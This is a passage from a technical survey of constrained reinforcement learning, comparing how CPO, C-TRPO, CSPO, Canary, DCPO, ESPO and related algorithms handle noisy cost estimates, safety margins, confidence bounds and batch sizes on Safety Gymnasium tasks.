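C-TRPO, the algorithm that builds the cost limit into the trust region, takes smaller steps toward the limit than CPO does. Let u be the distance from the current cost return up to the limit, and a the forecast rise in cost. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues add this term to the KL divergence:

    a − (u − a) × log( u / (u − a) )

C-TRPO adds a cost term to the KL divergence. For a small forecast rise in cost a, this term is about a²/(2u), where u is the estimated margin below the cost limit. With a radius δ of 0.01, the forecast cost can therefore rise by at most about √(0.02u). Suppose a policy is exactly at the limit but the batch estimate puts it 1 below. CPO may then raise the cost by 1, while C-TRPO may raise it by only about 0.14. How much this protects depends on the units of cost, because the KL divergence does not scale with them. In the theoretical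 formulation, costs are multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes the restriction much weaker than in this example.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023). Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. The usual cost limit in this suite is 25.

| Task | Final cost, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
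|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 25.1 | 18.8 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 23.1 | 20.0 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper Velocity | 25.7 | 20.4 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 117 | 186 |
| Racecar Circle | 23.1 | 21.7 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point Goal | 28.2 | 29.6 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Point Push | 28.9 | 27.1 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car Button | 33.5 | 36.8 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

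C-TRPO had much lower regret than CPO in three of the four velocity tasks, where the agent must run without exceeding a speed limit, and earned similar rewards. The two algorithms differed little on Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button. Averaged over all tasks, C-TRPO's final policy met the cost limit, but CPO's did not. TRPO-Lagrangian also ended within the cost limit but had higher regret than the other safe methods, which Milosevic and colleagues attribute to oscillation. They attribute C-TRPO's improvement over CPO to slower and less frequent oscillation around the limit. Delayed switching out of recovery accounts for only part of the improvement.

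On Ant Velocity, much of the difference could come from how far below the limit each algorithm stayed. Suppose a run has 500 updates, each batch holds 20 episodes, and σ is 25, which gives an SE of 5.6. A policy that stayed exactly at the limit would have a measured regret of about 1,100 from noise alone. One that stayed at C-TRPO's final cost of 18.8 would have about 190. Both figures are close to the measured ones, although the value of σ is a guess. On Car Button, by contrast, a steady excess of 8.5, as in CPO's final policy, would add 4,250 over 500 updates even without noise.

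Milosevic and colleagues report that regret from constraint violations flattened over time in most environments, whereas noise of constant size would make it grow at a steady rate. They suggest that the estimates become more accurate as training progresses. Unsafe starting policies may also contribute, since Yang and colleagues note that the initial policies in some navigation tasks can already violate the limit.

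CPO's constraint takes effect only near the limit, and Milosevic and colleagues also blame this for its overshoot. With exact forecasts, the last step would stop at the limit, so the late constraint does harm only when the forecast is wrong. If the true rise in cost is 30 percent larger than predicted, a step predicted to use up a remaining allowance of 5 leaves the policy 1.5 over the limit. With an allowance of 1, the same error leaves it 0.3 over. C-TRPO's smaller steps near the limit would reduce this overshoot whether the error came from sampling or from the linear model.

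### Adding noise on purpose

To show that noise causes violations, an experiment has to change the noise while keeping everything else the same. Milosevic and colleagues did this on Ant Velocity by adding white noise (independent random errors) to C-TRPO's estimated cost values. Cost regret rose as they added more noise.

This is direct evidence that errors in cost estimates can cause violations, but it covers only one task and one algorithm. It does not show how many of CPO's violations come from the noise already in its batches. White noise is independent at each step, so it partly cancels when the algorithm averages over time steps, whereas ordinary sampling error is correlated across the steps of a trajectory. Ant Velocity may also be unrepresentative, because C-TRPO's regret there was among the lowest of the eight tasks.

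The opposite experiment would reduce the natural noise by using larger batches for the same number of updates. In the simple model, four times as many trajectories would halve the regret from noise and leave the regret from bias almost unchanged.

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports a small illustrative example in which its method was more robust than CPO to errors in predicted action values. Its Safety Gym experiments suggest that recovery after violations can explain why earlier methods nearly satisfied their constraints. This is consistent with a policy that repeatedly crosses the limit and returns.

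### Persistent offsets in a 2026 benchmark

Belouadah and colleagues provide averages over a longer period, which make it easier to separate noise from persistent errors. Their algorithm, CSPO, is a primal-dual method with an extra correction that applies only when the policy exceeds the limit. For a cost gap c and cost gradient b, the shortest parameter change that closes the gap in the linear model is

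    x = −(c / ‖b‖²) × b

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the gap, because they consider full correction too aggressive with noisy gradients. They set α to 0.3 in navigation tasks and 0.85 in running tasks. In the simple model, these values would reduce the typical gap to 0.42 SE and 0.86 SE, but CSPO combines the correction with the reward and the usual multiplier, so these figures are only a rough guide.

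Noise in b makes ‖b‖² too large on average, which weakens the correction. CSPO limits and smooths the factor 1/‖b‖² to keep it stable. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still work less well when costs are sparse and cost gradients are noisy.

The experiments covered 12 algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 500 updates per run. The table gives the average cost over the last 100 updates, with 95 percent confidence intervals, for seven of the tasks. The cost limit is 25.

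| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 18.0 ± 0.7 | 24.5 ± 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 15.9 ± 0.8 | 18.0 ± 3.1 |
| Hopper | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| Car Button | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 23.4 ± 0.8 |
| Car Goal | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| Point Button | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 0.3 |
| Point Goal | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 24.8 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 0.4 |

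If each update canceled the estimated gap, errors would largely average out over 100 updates. With a standard error of 5.6, the average true cost of a run would typically be within 0.6 of the limit. CPO's cost was 2.4 above the limit on Car Goal and 8.3 above it on Car Button, but 5.4 below it on Ant. Its costs on Point Goal and Car Button were close to those in the C-TRPO benchmark, so the violations there are probably not specific to one set of runs. *KFCPO* (2025) also reports a Safety Gymnasium test in which CPO earned the highest reward but exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 28.05.

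These offsets rule out the simple model but not sampling noise as a cause. Belouadah and colleagues ran every algorithm in OmniSafe, where the sign of the estimated gap determines almost every CPO update. With a window of 50 episodes and a σ of 25, the standard error is 3.5. If recovery steps were one-third as effective as reward steps, the cost would settle 2.4 above the limit, as it did on Car Goal. The pattern across tasks also fits this explanation. Navigation costs are often sparse, which makes their gradients noisy and recovery weak, while speed costs can give a clearer signal. But the benchmark did not measure gradient quality, and biased critics or errors in the linear model could produce the same offsets.

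CSPO used batches of the same size and kept its average cost slightly below the limit in all four navigation tasks. Persistent violations are therefore avoidable despite the sampling noise at this batch size. The noise may still explain why CPO violates the limit, since CSPO's multiplier combines information from many batches.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long violations lasted after the first 30 percent of training, for six algorithms that did not include CPO or C-TRPO. In the simple model, a measured violation lasts 1.5 updates on average. CSPO's violations lasted 2.3 to 8.2 updates, depending on the task, and PPO-Lagrangian's lasted 5.1 to 26.3. A slowly adjusting multiplier would produce violations this long, but independent errors would not. Averaging costs over earlier batches would make the violations appear even longer.

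## Safety margins, confidence bounds and delayed switching

CPO targets exactly the cost limit, so even unbiased errors in the cost estimates put about half of its policies over the limit. If the errors can't be removed, the algorithm can allow for them by targeting a lower cost, adding artificial cost near danger, or staying in recovery longer. All of these reduce reward somewhat.

### How large a margin has to be

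Suppose the algorithm aims for a cost return of d − h, where h is a safety margin. In the simple model where each update cancels the estimated gap, the next policy's true cost return is d − h − e, where e is the latest estimation error. The policy violates the limit only if e is below −h. For normal errors, the chance of this is Φ(−h/SE), which gives a margin of

    h = z × SE

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the accepted chance of violation.

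For CPO's simulated humanoid, with 50 trajectories per batch and a σ of 10, the SE is 1.41. At 95 percent confidence for a single update, z is 1.645 and the margin is 2.3, so with a limit of 10 the algorithm should aim for 7.7. For 95 percent confidence over 500 updates, the union bound allows each update a failure probability of 0.0001, so z is 3.72 and the margin is 5.3, more than half the limit. Four times as many trajectories would halve both margins.

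| Margin | Chance that a policy violates the limit | Expected cost regret over 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 282 |
| 0.7 | 31% | 140 |
| 1.4 | 16% | 59 |
| 2.3 | 5% | 15 |
| 5.3 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

A margin of 2.3 removes 95 percent of the regret. Raising it to 5.3 removes nearly all of the rest but lowers every policy's allowable cost by another 3 units. That may be worthwhile if a single violation is unacceptable, but not if the harm is proportional to the total excess cost.

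The margin also makes CPO switch to recovery sooner, because it adds h to the estimated gap. If the largest predicted cost change m is 1.41, a policy with a true gap of 2 triggers a recovery step in 66 percent of batches without a margin and 98 percent with h = 2.3. For a policy exactly at the limit, the same margin raises the chance from 16 to 74 percent.

In practice, σ is unknown and must be estimated from the batch. Using Student's t distribution to allow for this raises the two margins only slightly, to 2.4 and 5.7. Skewed costs are a bigger problem. If the delivery robot never gets stuck during a batch, the calculated SE is zero, and so is the margin. Estimating σ from several earlier batches would help if they contain some of the rare events.

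### What a margin cannot fix

A margin based on the standard error does not allow for bias. Suppose a biased critic makes every cost forecast too low by 1. With 50 trajectories and a margin of 2.3, the cost settles 1.3 below the limit and 17 percent of policies violate it. With 500 trajectories, the standard error falls to 0.45 and the margin to 0.74, but the bias is still 1, so the cost settles 0.26 above the limit and 72 percent of policies violate it. The average violation also rises, from 0.13 to 0.34. More data makes this algorithm less safe because it shrinks the margin, which had also been offsetting the bias.

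A margin makes recovery start earlier, but it does not make recovery steps more effective when the cost gradient is inaccurate. If the sign of the estimated gap decides the type of every update, and a recovery step lowers the cost by one-tenth as much as a reward step raises it, the cost settles 1.3 SE above the target. A margin would have to cover this offset as well as the random error. If the estimated gradient is so poor that recovery steps raise the true cost, no margin can bring the cost down.

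### Adding cost near dangerous states

Achiam and colleagues recommended building a factor of safety into CPO because of its approximations. Instead of lowering the limit, they increased the cost, a technique called cost shaping:

    C⁺ = C + Δ,   with Δ ≥ 0

Here Δ is the learned prediction mentioned earlier, the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. If J_Δ is the expected discounted sum of Δ, the constraint becomes

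    J_C ≤ d − J_Δ

so J_Δ acts as a margin that depends on the policy. If the predicted probability averages 2 percent over a 1,000-step trajectory at γ = 0.995, J_Δ is about 4, which is 40 percent of a limit of 10. A policy that keeps well away from the unsafe region has a J_Δ close to zero and loses almost nothing.

Unlike a fixed margin, cost shaping also changes the cost gradient. Because near misses count toward the cost, the gradient contains information about danger even when a batch has few actual violations. However, J_Δ does not depend on the standard error, so it does not shrink as the batch grows, and it provides no margin against dangers that the learned model fails to detect.

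Achiam and colleagues tested CPO with and without cost shaping and found that the shaping almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. But they did not compare it with a fixed margin of the same average size, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from placing extra cost near danger and how much from a stricter constraint. The same question applies to MICE, which adds cost near remembered dangerous states. Gao and colleagues rely on MICE's trust region to keep the next policy close enough to the current one for those memories to remain relevant.

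### Setting the limit below zero

When a task allows no violations, the cost limit is already zero, so a safety margin would make it negative. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with a limit of zero, and neither reached zero violations even after convergence. They saw the cost oscillate around the limit, so they tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy when costs are never negative.

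With a limit of −0.1, CPO had almost no violations, and with a limit of −1.0 it had none. Reward fell sharply in both cases. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

He et al. explain that a negative limit makes CPO consider only the constraint. This happens because CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward, when the estimated gap between cost and limit exceeds m, the largest predicted cost change. With a limit of −1, the estimated gap is at least 1 for every policy. As the policy becomes safer, costs disappear from the batch and m shrinks toward zero, so eventually every update is a recovery step. With a limit of −0.1, CPO can still consider reward while m is above 0.1. With a limit of zero, a batch with no cost gives a gap of zero and almost no cost gradient, so CPO raises reward with little restraint until violations reappear.

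In a primal-dual method, the multiplier rises or falls with the estimated cost minus the limit. At a limit of zero, this gap is never negative, so the multiplier already never falls. A negative limit makes the multiplier rise faster but does not trigger a separate type of update, which may be why it had so little effect on PPO-Lagrangian.

A clean batch also doesn't prove that a policy is safe. If 50 independent trajectories have no cost, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the probability of a costly trajectory is still 5.8 percent.

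He and colleagues also tried a denser cost, which penalized every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but again lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came near zero violations with satisfactory reward. AutoCost searches for an added cost by starting with 50 small neural networks, each defining a different one, and training both algorithms with every candidate. It keeps the 10 percent with the fewest violations and creates the next generation by randomly changing their parameters. The resulting cost function led to zero violations with reward comparable to the baselines across several tasks and robots. This result is stronger evidence that the placement of extra cost matters than CPO's ablation, because lowering the limit alone had reduced reward so much. But each generation requires 100 training runs, and the agents can behave unsafely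 in all of them, so the search is practical only in simulation.

Wagner and colleagues address the loss of reward that occurs when the cost limit is zero by adding a safety bias in SB-TRPO. The safety bias is the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each step must achieve. Setting this fraction to 1 gives the CPO update.

### Staying in recovery for longer

Hysteresis, which means using two switching thresholds instead of one, can reduce switching between reward steps and recovery steps. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly, so most thermostats use two temperatures, for example turning it on below 19 and off above 21.

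In C-TRPO, Milosevic and colleagues end recovery when the estimated cost falls to 0.8 of the limit, which is 20 when the limit is 25. They introduced the rule because a policy that starts out unsafe can otherwise get stuck at the limit, where C-TRPO's trust region allows only small updates. They also suggest that estimates of the modified divergence are more reliable further inside the safe set.

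Suppose the true cost stays at 25 and the SE is 5.6, as in the earlier example with 20 episodes per batch. Without hysteresis, each batch has a 50 percent chance of ending a recovery, so a recovery lasts two updates on average. With hysteresis, the chance falls to 19 percent and the average recovery lasts more than five updates, so the algorithm switches about half as often.

Sampling error can still end a recovery too early. If each recovery step lowers the true cost by 1, starting from 25, the average true cost when recovery ends is about 22.6, not 20. This is another case of selection bias, because recovery tends to end on a batch that underestimates the cost. A false alarm also interrupts reward optimization for longer, because the algorithm needs a low enough estimate before it can return to optimizing reward.

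Milosevic and colleagues trained CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis on eight tasks, with five seeds each. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. Even without hysteresis, C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so much of C-TRPO's advantage comes from its modified trust region. The result is encouraging for CPO users because hysteresis needs only a small code change and no extra data. But hysteresis also lowers the average cost, and the ablation did not test CPO with a fixed margin that lowers the average cost equally. The improvement may therefore come partly from a lower target rather than from less switching.

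*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses a similar rule inspired by bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between two extreme settings. Once the policy violates the cost limit, the algorithm takes recovery updates until the cost falls below a lower switching value. The gap between the limit and this value leaves room for normal updates before the next recovery, which is meant to prevent frequent switching.

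The method met the limit in all five test tasks, while CPO violated it in four. In an ablation on Point-Circle, removing the recovery update raised the cost to 15, well over the limit, and also increased reward. The recovery update therefore matters, but the ablation removed both the switching rule and the recovery direction designed to preserve reward, so it does not show how much the switching rule contributes by itself.

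### Confidence bounds inside the update

An algorithm can also recompute the margin from the data during training by constraining an upper confidence bound on the cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, do this for language models. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. The language model then learns to maximize helpfulness subject to

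    μ̂ + K × σ̂ ≤ τ

Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the average and standard deviation of the sampled costs, and τ is the cost limit. One choice for K is t/√n, where n is the number of samples and t comes from Student's t distribution. K × σ̂ is then the earlier margin, z × SE, with a small correction for estimating σ. At 95 percent confidence, K is 0.24 for 50 samples and 0.023 for 5,000. Each prompt and response provides an independent cost, so a language model can have a much smaller margin than a robot that needs 1,000 steps to produce one trajectory.

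The standard deviation also depends on the policy, so this constraint favors responses whose costs vary less. A fixed margin has no such effect.

Chittepu and colleagues use a larger K than this formula gives because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, which makes the final one look safer than it is. They also hold out part of the data for a safety test after training. The test samples responses from the finished model and calculates a new upper confidence bound on their average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the user can go back to an earlier model.

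Because the trained model is fixed before the test, it can't have exploited errors in the held-out data. This solves the selection problem that remains in CPO's line search. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method returns an unsafe model with probability no higher than a level the user chooses. In experiments with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods.

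The guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so neither the constraint nor the test detects a harmful response that the cost model rates as harmless. Similarly, a margin for sampling error does not cover critic bias. Using the t distribution also requires the sample average to be approximately normal. Hoeffding's inequality can replace it but gives a wider bound.

Applying the same test to every CPO update would be harder because collecting trajectories from an untested robot policy could cause the accident that the constraint is meant to prevent, whereas sampling harmful text from a model in a laboratory need not hurt anyone. CPO could instead check each candidate policy on a second batch of data from the current policy. This would remove the selection bias, but not the error from using the current policy's states in place of the candidate's.

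Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a margin that covers every update in a run. Their algorithm follows the reward gradient as closely as possible but lets each update use only a fraction of the remaining distance to the limit. In simplified notation, the margin is

    bias in cost + e + (bias in gradient + e)² / k

where e is an allowance for sampling error and k depends on the algorithm's settings and the smoothness of the constraint. If the starting policy is safe, the cost exceeds the limit by at most this amount throughout K updates, with probability at least 1 − Kp, where p is the failure probability for one update. Tightening the constraint by the same amount keeps every policy within the limit with that probability. The result assumes small enough steps and that each update's estimated problem has a solution.

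Unlike z × SE, this margin includes bias, but the user has to know an upper bound on that bias. Mestres and colleagues say they have no tight bounds for the estimates in their experiments. The margin also requires a lot of data. For costs between 0 and 199, an e of 1 and 95 percent confidence over 500 updates, the condition on the cost estimate alone requires about 840,000 trajectories per update. The condition on the gradient requires more trajectories as the number of policy parameters grows.

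They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet these conditions and that the guarantees are loose. In simulation, a humanoid robot learned to squat with fewer safety violations and better performance than with CPO. The resulting policies also worked on a real humanoid, and a drone trained with the same method avoided obstacles. These results support the way the algorithm chooses its steps but do not test the margin.

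*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2023) proves that a suitable margin can eliminate the violation in primal-dual methods while the policy still approaches the best reward, apart from an error due to the limited set of policies. Halving the remaining reward shortfall takes about 16 times as many samples. The convergence analysis averages over iterations, so it gives no guarantee for individual CPO updates, and the experiments used only a randomly generated task.

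### Limiting the chance of a high-cost trajectory

The margins so far protect the average cost, but Tangri and Calliess constrain the probability that a single trajectory costs more than ℓ. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality. For a cost with average μ and standard deviation σ, the inequality states that

    P(cost ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²)

for any positive x. Setting x = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

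    μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

This has the same form as the confidence bound for language models, but the multiplier does not depend on the number of trajectories. For ε = 0.02, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. More data makes μ and σ more accurate without reducing the margin, because the margin allows for real differences between trajectories. If costs were normally distributed, a margin of 2.05 standard deviations would be enough. Cantelli's inequality requires a larger margin because it holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and no bound that uses only μ and σ can be tighter without further assumptions.

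To use this constraint in a trust region, the algorithm has to predict how an update changes the variance. Ignoring discounting, Canary divides the squared cost of a trajectory into one term per step:

    c² + 2yc

where c is the cost of the step and y is the total cost before it. If two steps cost 2 and 3, their terms are 4 and 9 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 21, which add up to 5². Canary includes y in the state, so a critic can predict the future sum of these terms just as it predicts ordinary costs.

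Canary then chooses among its three kinds of update as described earlier, raising reward only when a step can satisfy both the average-cost limit and the Cantelli constraint.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on EcoAnt, PointGoal and IcyLake, with ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds per task. In EcoAnt, a simulated ant runs forward on a limited battery, and its cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is the small grid with icy tiles. They compared Canary with CPO under the indicator constraint described earlier, and with CVaR-CPO, which constrains the average cost of the highest-cost trajectories. The table covers the second half of training. Fluctuation is the standard deviation of the violation probability within a run, in percentage points.

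| Task and method | Violation probability | Fluctuation | Seeds within the 2% threshold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: Canary | 0.2% | 0.14 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt: CPO | 3.0% | 0.42 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt: CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 1.68 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal: Canary | 1.1% | 0.61 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal: CPO | 6.0% | 3.10 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal: CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 1.18 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake: Canary | 1.6% | 0.71 | 87% | 0.67 |
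| IcyLake: CPO | 4.1% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake: CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability in every task, but also the lowest reward of these three methods. On EcoAnt, its violation probability was one-tenth of the threshold, so a less conservative method could have safely earned more reward.

### Conservatism or lower variance?

Tangri and Calliess attribute Canary's reliability to both its conservative constraint and the lower relative variance of its estimates. Conservatism appears to matter more, at least for the share of seeds within the threshold. On EcoAnt, Canary's violation probability was 1.8 percentage points below the threshold. Even if it had fluctuated as much as CPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, it would have been more than four standard deviations below the threshold. CPO's violation probability was 1 point above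 the threshold, so reducing its fluctuation to Canary's level would not have made it comply.

Fluctuation within a run also has little effect on the count of safe seeds. A seed counts as safe if its violation probability, averaged over the second half of training, is at most 2 percent, and ups and downs largely cancel in that average. On IcyLake, Canary and CVaR-CPO fluctuated almost equally, but Canary had many more safe seeds because its average violation probability was lower.

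Lower variance could still help indirectly. A noisy cost gradient weakens recovery steps and can keep the average cost above the limit, which might explain CPO's steady 3 percent on EcoAnt. One could test this by training CPO with a stricter threshold until its violation probability matched Canary's. If Canary then earned more reward, its lower variance would be a likely reason. The published comparison does not include this test.

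On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of Canary's seeds satisfied the Cantelli constraint on average in the second half of training. The median distance between the average cost and ℓ was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. Violation probabilities were still low because the Cantelli bound is conservative, covering a worst case more extreme than the actual cost distribution. These results also suggest that many of Canary's updates went toward satisfying the constraint instead of raising reward. On IcyLake, 22 of 30 seeds went further inside the constraint than necessary, which sacrificed additional reward.

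A normal distribution would be a poor substitute for Cantelli's inequality in these tasks. At 6.1 standard deviations, it gives a violation probability of about one in a billion, roughly two million times lower than the measured rate on EcoAnt. A user could instead relax Canary's threshold, ε. In a separate test on IcyLake with 500 seeds, violation rates settled between a quarter and half of each threshold Tangri and Calliess set. Setting ε to 4 percent might therefore keep the actual rate below 2 percent and earn a higher reward, but Cantelli's inequality would then guarantee only that the rate is at most 4 percent.

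## Larger batches and better estimators

A safety margin allows for estimation error but lowers reward. An algorithm can instead reduce the error by collecting more data, training a better critic, simulating extra experience or checking each step on separate data.

### The price of a larger batch

Halving the standard error for CPO's simulated humanoid would take four times as many trajectories, or 200,000 time steps per update instead of 50,000. With a budget of 10 million time steps, the number of updates falls from 200 to 50. In the simple model where each update cancels the estimated gap, the total excess cost over all trajectories in the run halves. But the policy has fewer updates in which to improve, and compensating with larger updates would increase the model error.

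More data changes the choice between a feasible step and a recovery step only when the cost gap is fairly close to the threshold m. The table gives the chance that the estimated gap falls on the wrong side of m = 1.41.

| True gap | SE of 1 | SE of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

The benefit peaks at 16 percentage points, when the true gap is about two-thirds of the original standard error from the threshold. When the gap is closer to the threshold than that, mistakes remain common but do little harm.

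An algorithm could therefore collect a normal batch and add more data only if the estimated gap is within two SEs of m. With an SE of 1, a policy with a gap of 2 would need the extra data 92 percent of the time, and one with a gap of 4 only 28 percent. The user has to fix the amount of extra data in advance, because an algorithm that kept sampling until the estimate fell below m could stop just because of a lucky run of trajectories. The savings may also be small in practice, because m is close to zero in OmniSafe's code, so a policy at the limit would need the extra data in about 95 percent of batches.

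### Adjusting the batch to conflict between reward and cost

Other rules set the batch size from the gradients. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), which defines a safe update as one that does not reduce performance, sets the batch size to maximize the guaranteed improvement per trajectory. This requires a larger batch when the estimated gradient is small, because the same noise distorts a small gradient more. If the gradient halves, keeping the noise in proportion takes four times as many trajectories.

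Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), which Gu, Shi and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024), uses the conflict between reward and cost instead. It has three modes:

- If the estimated cost is well above the limit, the update only reduces cost.
- If the cost is within a band around the limit, the update combines the reward and cost gradients.
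- If the cost is below the band, the update only raises reward.

Inside the band, ESPO measures the angle between the direction that raises reward and the direction that lowers cost. If the angle is above 90 degrees, the directions conflict, and ESPO removes the part of each that opposes the other, combines what remains, and enlarges the next batch. In all other cases, it shrinks the next batch.

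Gu and colleagues compared ESPO with five algorithms, including CRPO and PCPO, using at least three random seeds. All the methods made 500 updates.

| Task | Steps, ESPO | Steps, baselines | Batch in conflict | Batch otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.7 million | 8 million | +10% | −30% |
| Walker | 6.2 million | 8 million | Unchanged | −50% |
| Humanoid Standup | 5.1 million | 8 million | Unchanged | −50% |
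| Hopper Velocity | 7.3 million | 10 million | +10% | −40% |
| Ant Velocity | 7.6 million | 10 million | +10% | −40% |

ESPO used 22 to 36 percent fewer steps, kept the cost within the limit and earned similar or higher reward. The savings came from the smaller batches. Enlarging a batch by 10 percent lowers the standard error by less than 5 percent, and two of the tasks never used a larger batch. The experiments did not include a version of ESPO with a fixed batch of the same average size, so they do not show that adapting the size was better than simply using less data. In an ablation on Walker, enlarging the batch by 20 percent during conflicts increased reward but also used more data.

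The rule also shrinks the batch when the policy is far over the limit. Cutting the batch by 40 percent raises the SE of the cost gap by 29 percent. This matters little for a large, obvious violation, but the smaller batch also makes the cost gradient noisier, which weakens the cost-reducing step.

ESPO switched to pure cost reduction in 3 of 500 updates on Humanoid Standup, compared with 322 for CRPO. Part of the difference comes from the band, which extended 300 above the limit of 1,400 in this task.

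Gu and colleagues prove that ESPO converges at the same rate as CRPO in tasks with finitely many states and actions. They also prove that it needs fewer samples than a version with a fixed batch size, but only by assuming that estimation error falls linearly with batch size. Under the usual 1/√N rate, each additional sample reduces the error less than the one before. If errors counted twice as much in conflicting updates, the best split of a fixed sample budget would give those updates 59 percent more data than the others.

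Noise can also hide a conflict between the reward and cost gradients. Suppose each estimated gradient has a cosine of 0.11 with its true value, as in the earlier calculation for 50 trajectories, and the errors are independent and spread evenly over 9,012 parameters. If the true gradients conflict strongly, with a cosine of −0.5, ESPO would detect the conflict in only about 72 percent of batches. It would also falsely detect a conflict in 28 percent of batches if the true cosine were 0.5.

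### Predicting a distribution of costs

A distributional cost critic predicts how likely different future costs are instead of a single average, so it can distinguish a state where the future cost is always 10 from one where it is either 0 or 1,000.

*Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* (Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2023) added distributional critics to CPO. The resulting algorithm, Distributional Constrained Policy Optimization (DCPO), represents future reward and cost with 102 values each. It uses the cost distribution to calculate the probability that the cost exceeds the limit, then multiplies the estimated cost return, the limit and therefore the gap between them by the same factor.

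With the published settings, the factor is 1 + 100P when the policy is over the limit. If the estimated gap is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the rescaled gap is 5.1. At m = 1.41, CPO would take a feasible step, but DCPO takes a recovery step. When the policy is under the limit, the factor is almost always 0.85, so an update can use only 85 percent of the remaining allowance.

The DCPO experiments used a simulated supply chain that may break production and inventory limits at most 15 times per episode, with ten seeds per method.

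| Algorithm | Average cost, relative to the limit | Standard deviation of cost | Reward, relative to DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.49 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| CPO | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.50 |
| DCPO | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

DCPO met the limit on average, and its costs varied about half as much as CPO's. In an ablation without the rescaling, DCPO learned faster than CPO and its reward varied 40 percent less between runs, but its final cost and reward were similar to CPO's. The distributional critics therefore made training more predictable, while the rescaling brought the cost down by treating the limit more strictly. Running CPO with a lower limit might also have reduced its cost.

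P also does not measure the uncertainty in the estimated average. If trajectory costs are normal with an average of 9 and a σ of 10, a single trajectory exceeds a limit of 10 with probability 0.46. Increasing the batch from 50 to 5,000 trajectories reduces the SE from 1.4 to 0.14 but does not change this probability. An algorithm that treats P as the uncertainty in the average would remain conservative long after it had enough data.

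Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, use the predicted spread more directly. Their algorithm, SDAC, constrains the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is 1.27 at their stricter setting, which had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method on four Safety Gym tasks. When SDAC constrained only the average, its cost stayed almost exactly at the limit in three tasks and exceeded it in the fourth, so much of the improvement comes from the stricter constraint.

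Training SDAC's critic involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as GAE. Kim and colleagues mix training targets computed over different numbers of steps, and a higher λ gives more weight to the longer ones. On Point Goal, raising λ reduced violations but also reduced reward, and they attribute the lower reward to higher variance. CPO's experiments favored a lower λ for costs, but CPO's λ controlled the advantage estimates, while SDAC's controls how the critic learns.

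More recent algorithms that learn from stored data also model the distribution of costs. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) uses distributional critics to stabilize cost predictions and separately limits the cost of exploration. In ablations, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) found that modeling the cost distribution was crucial for safety.

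### Simulated experience

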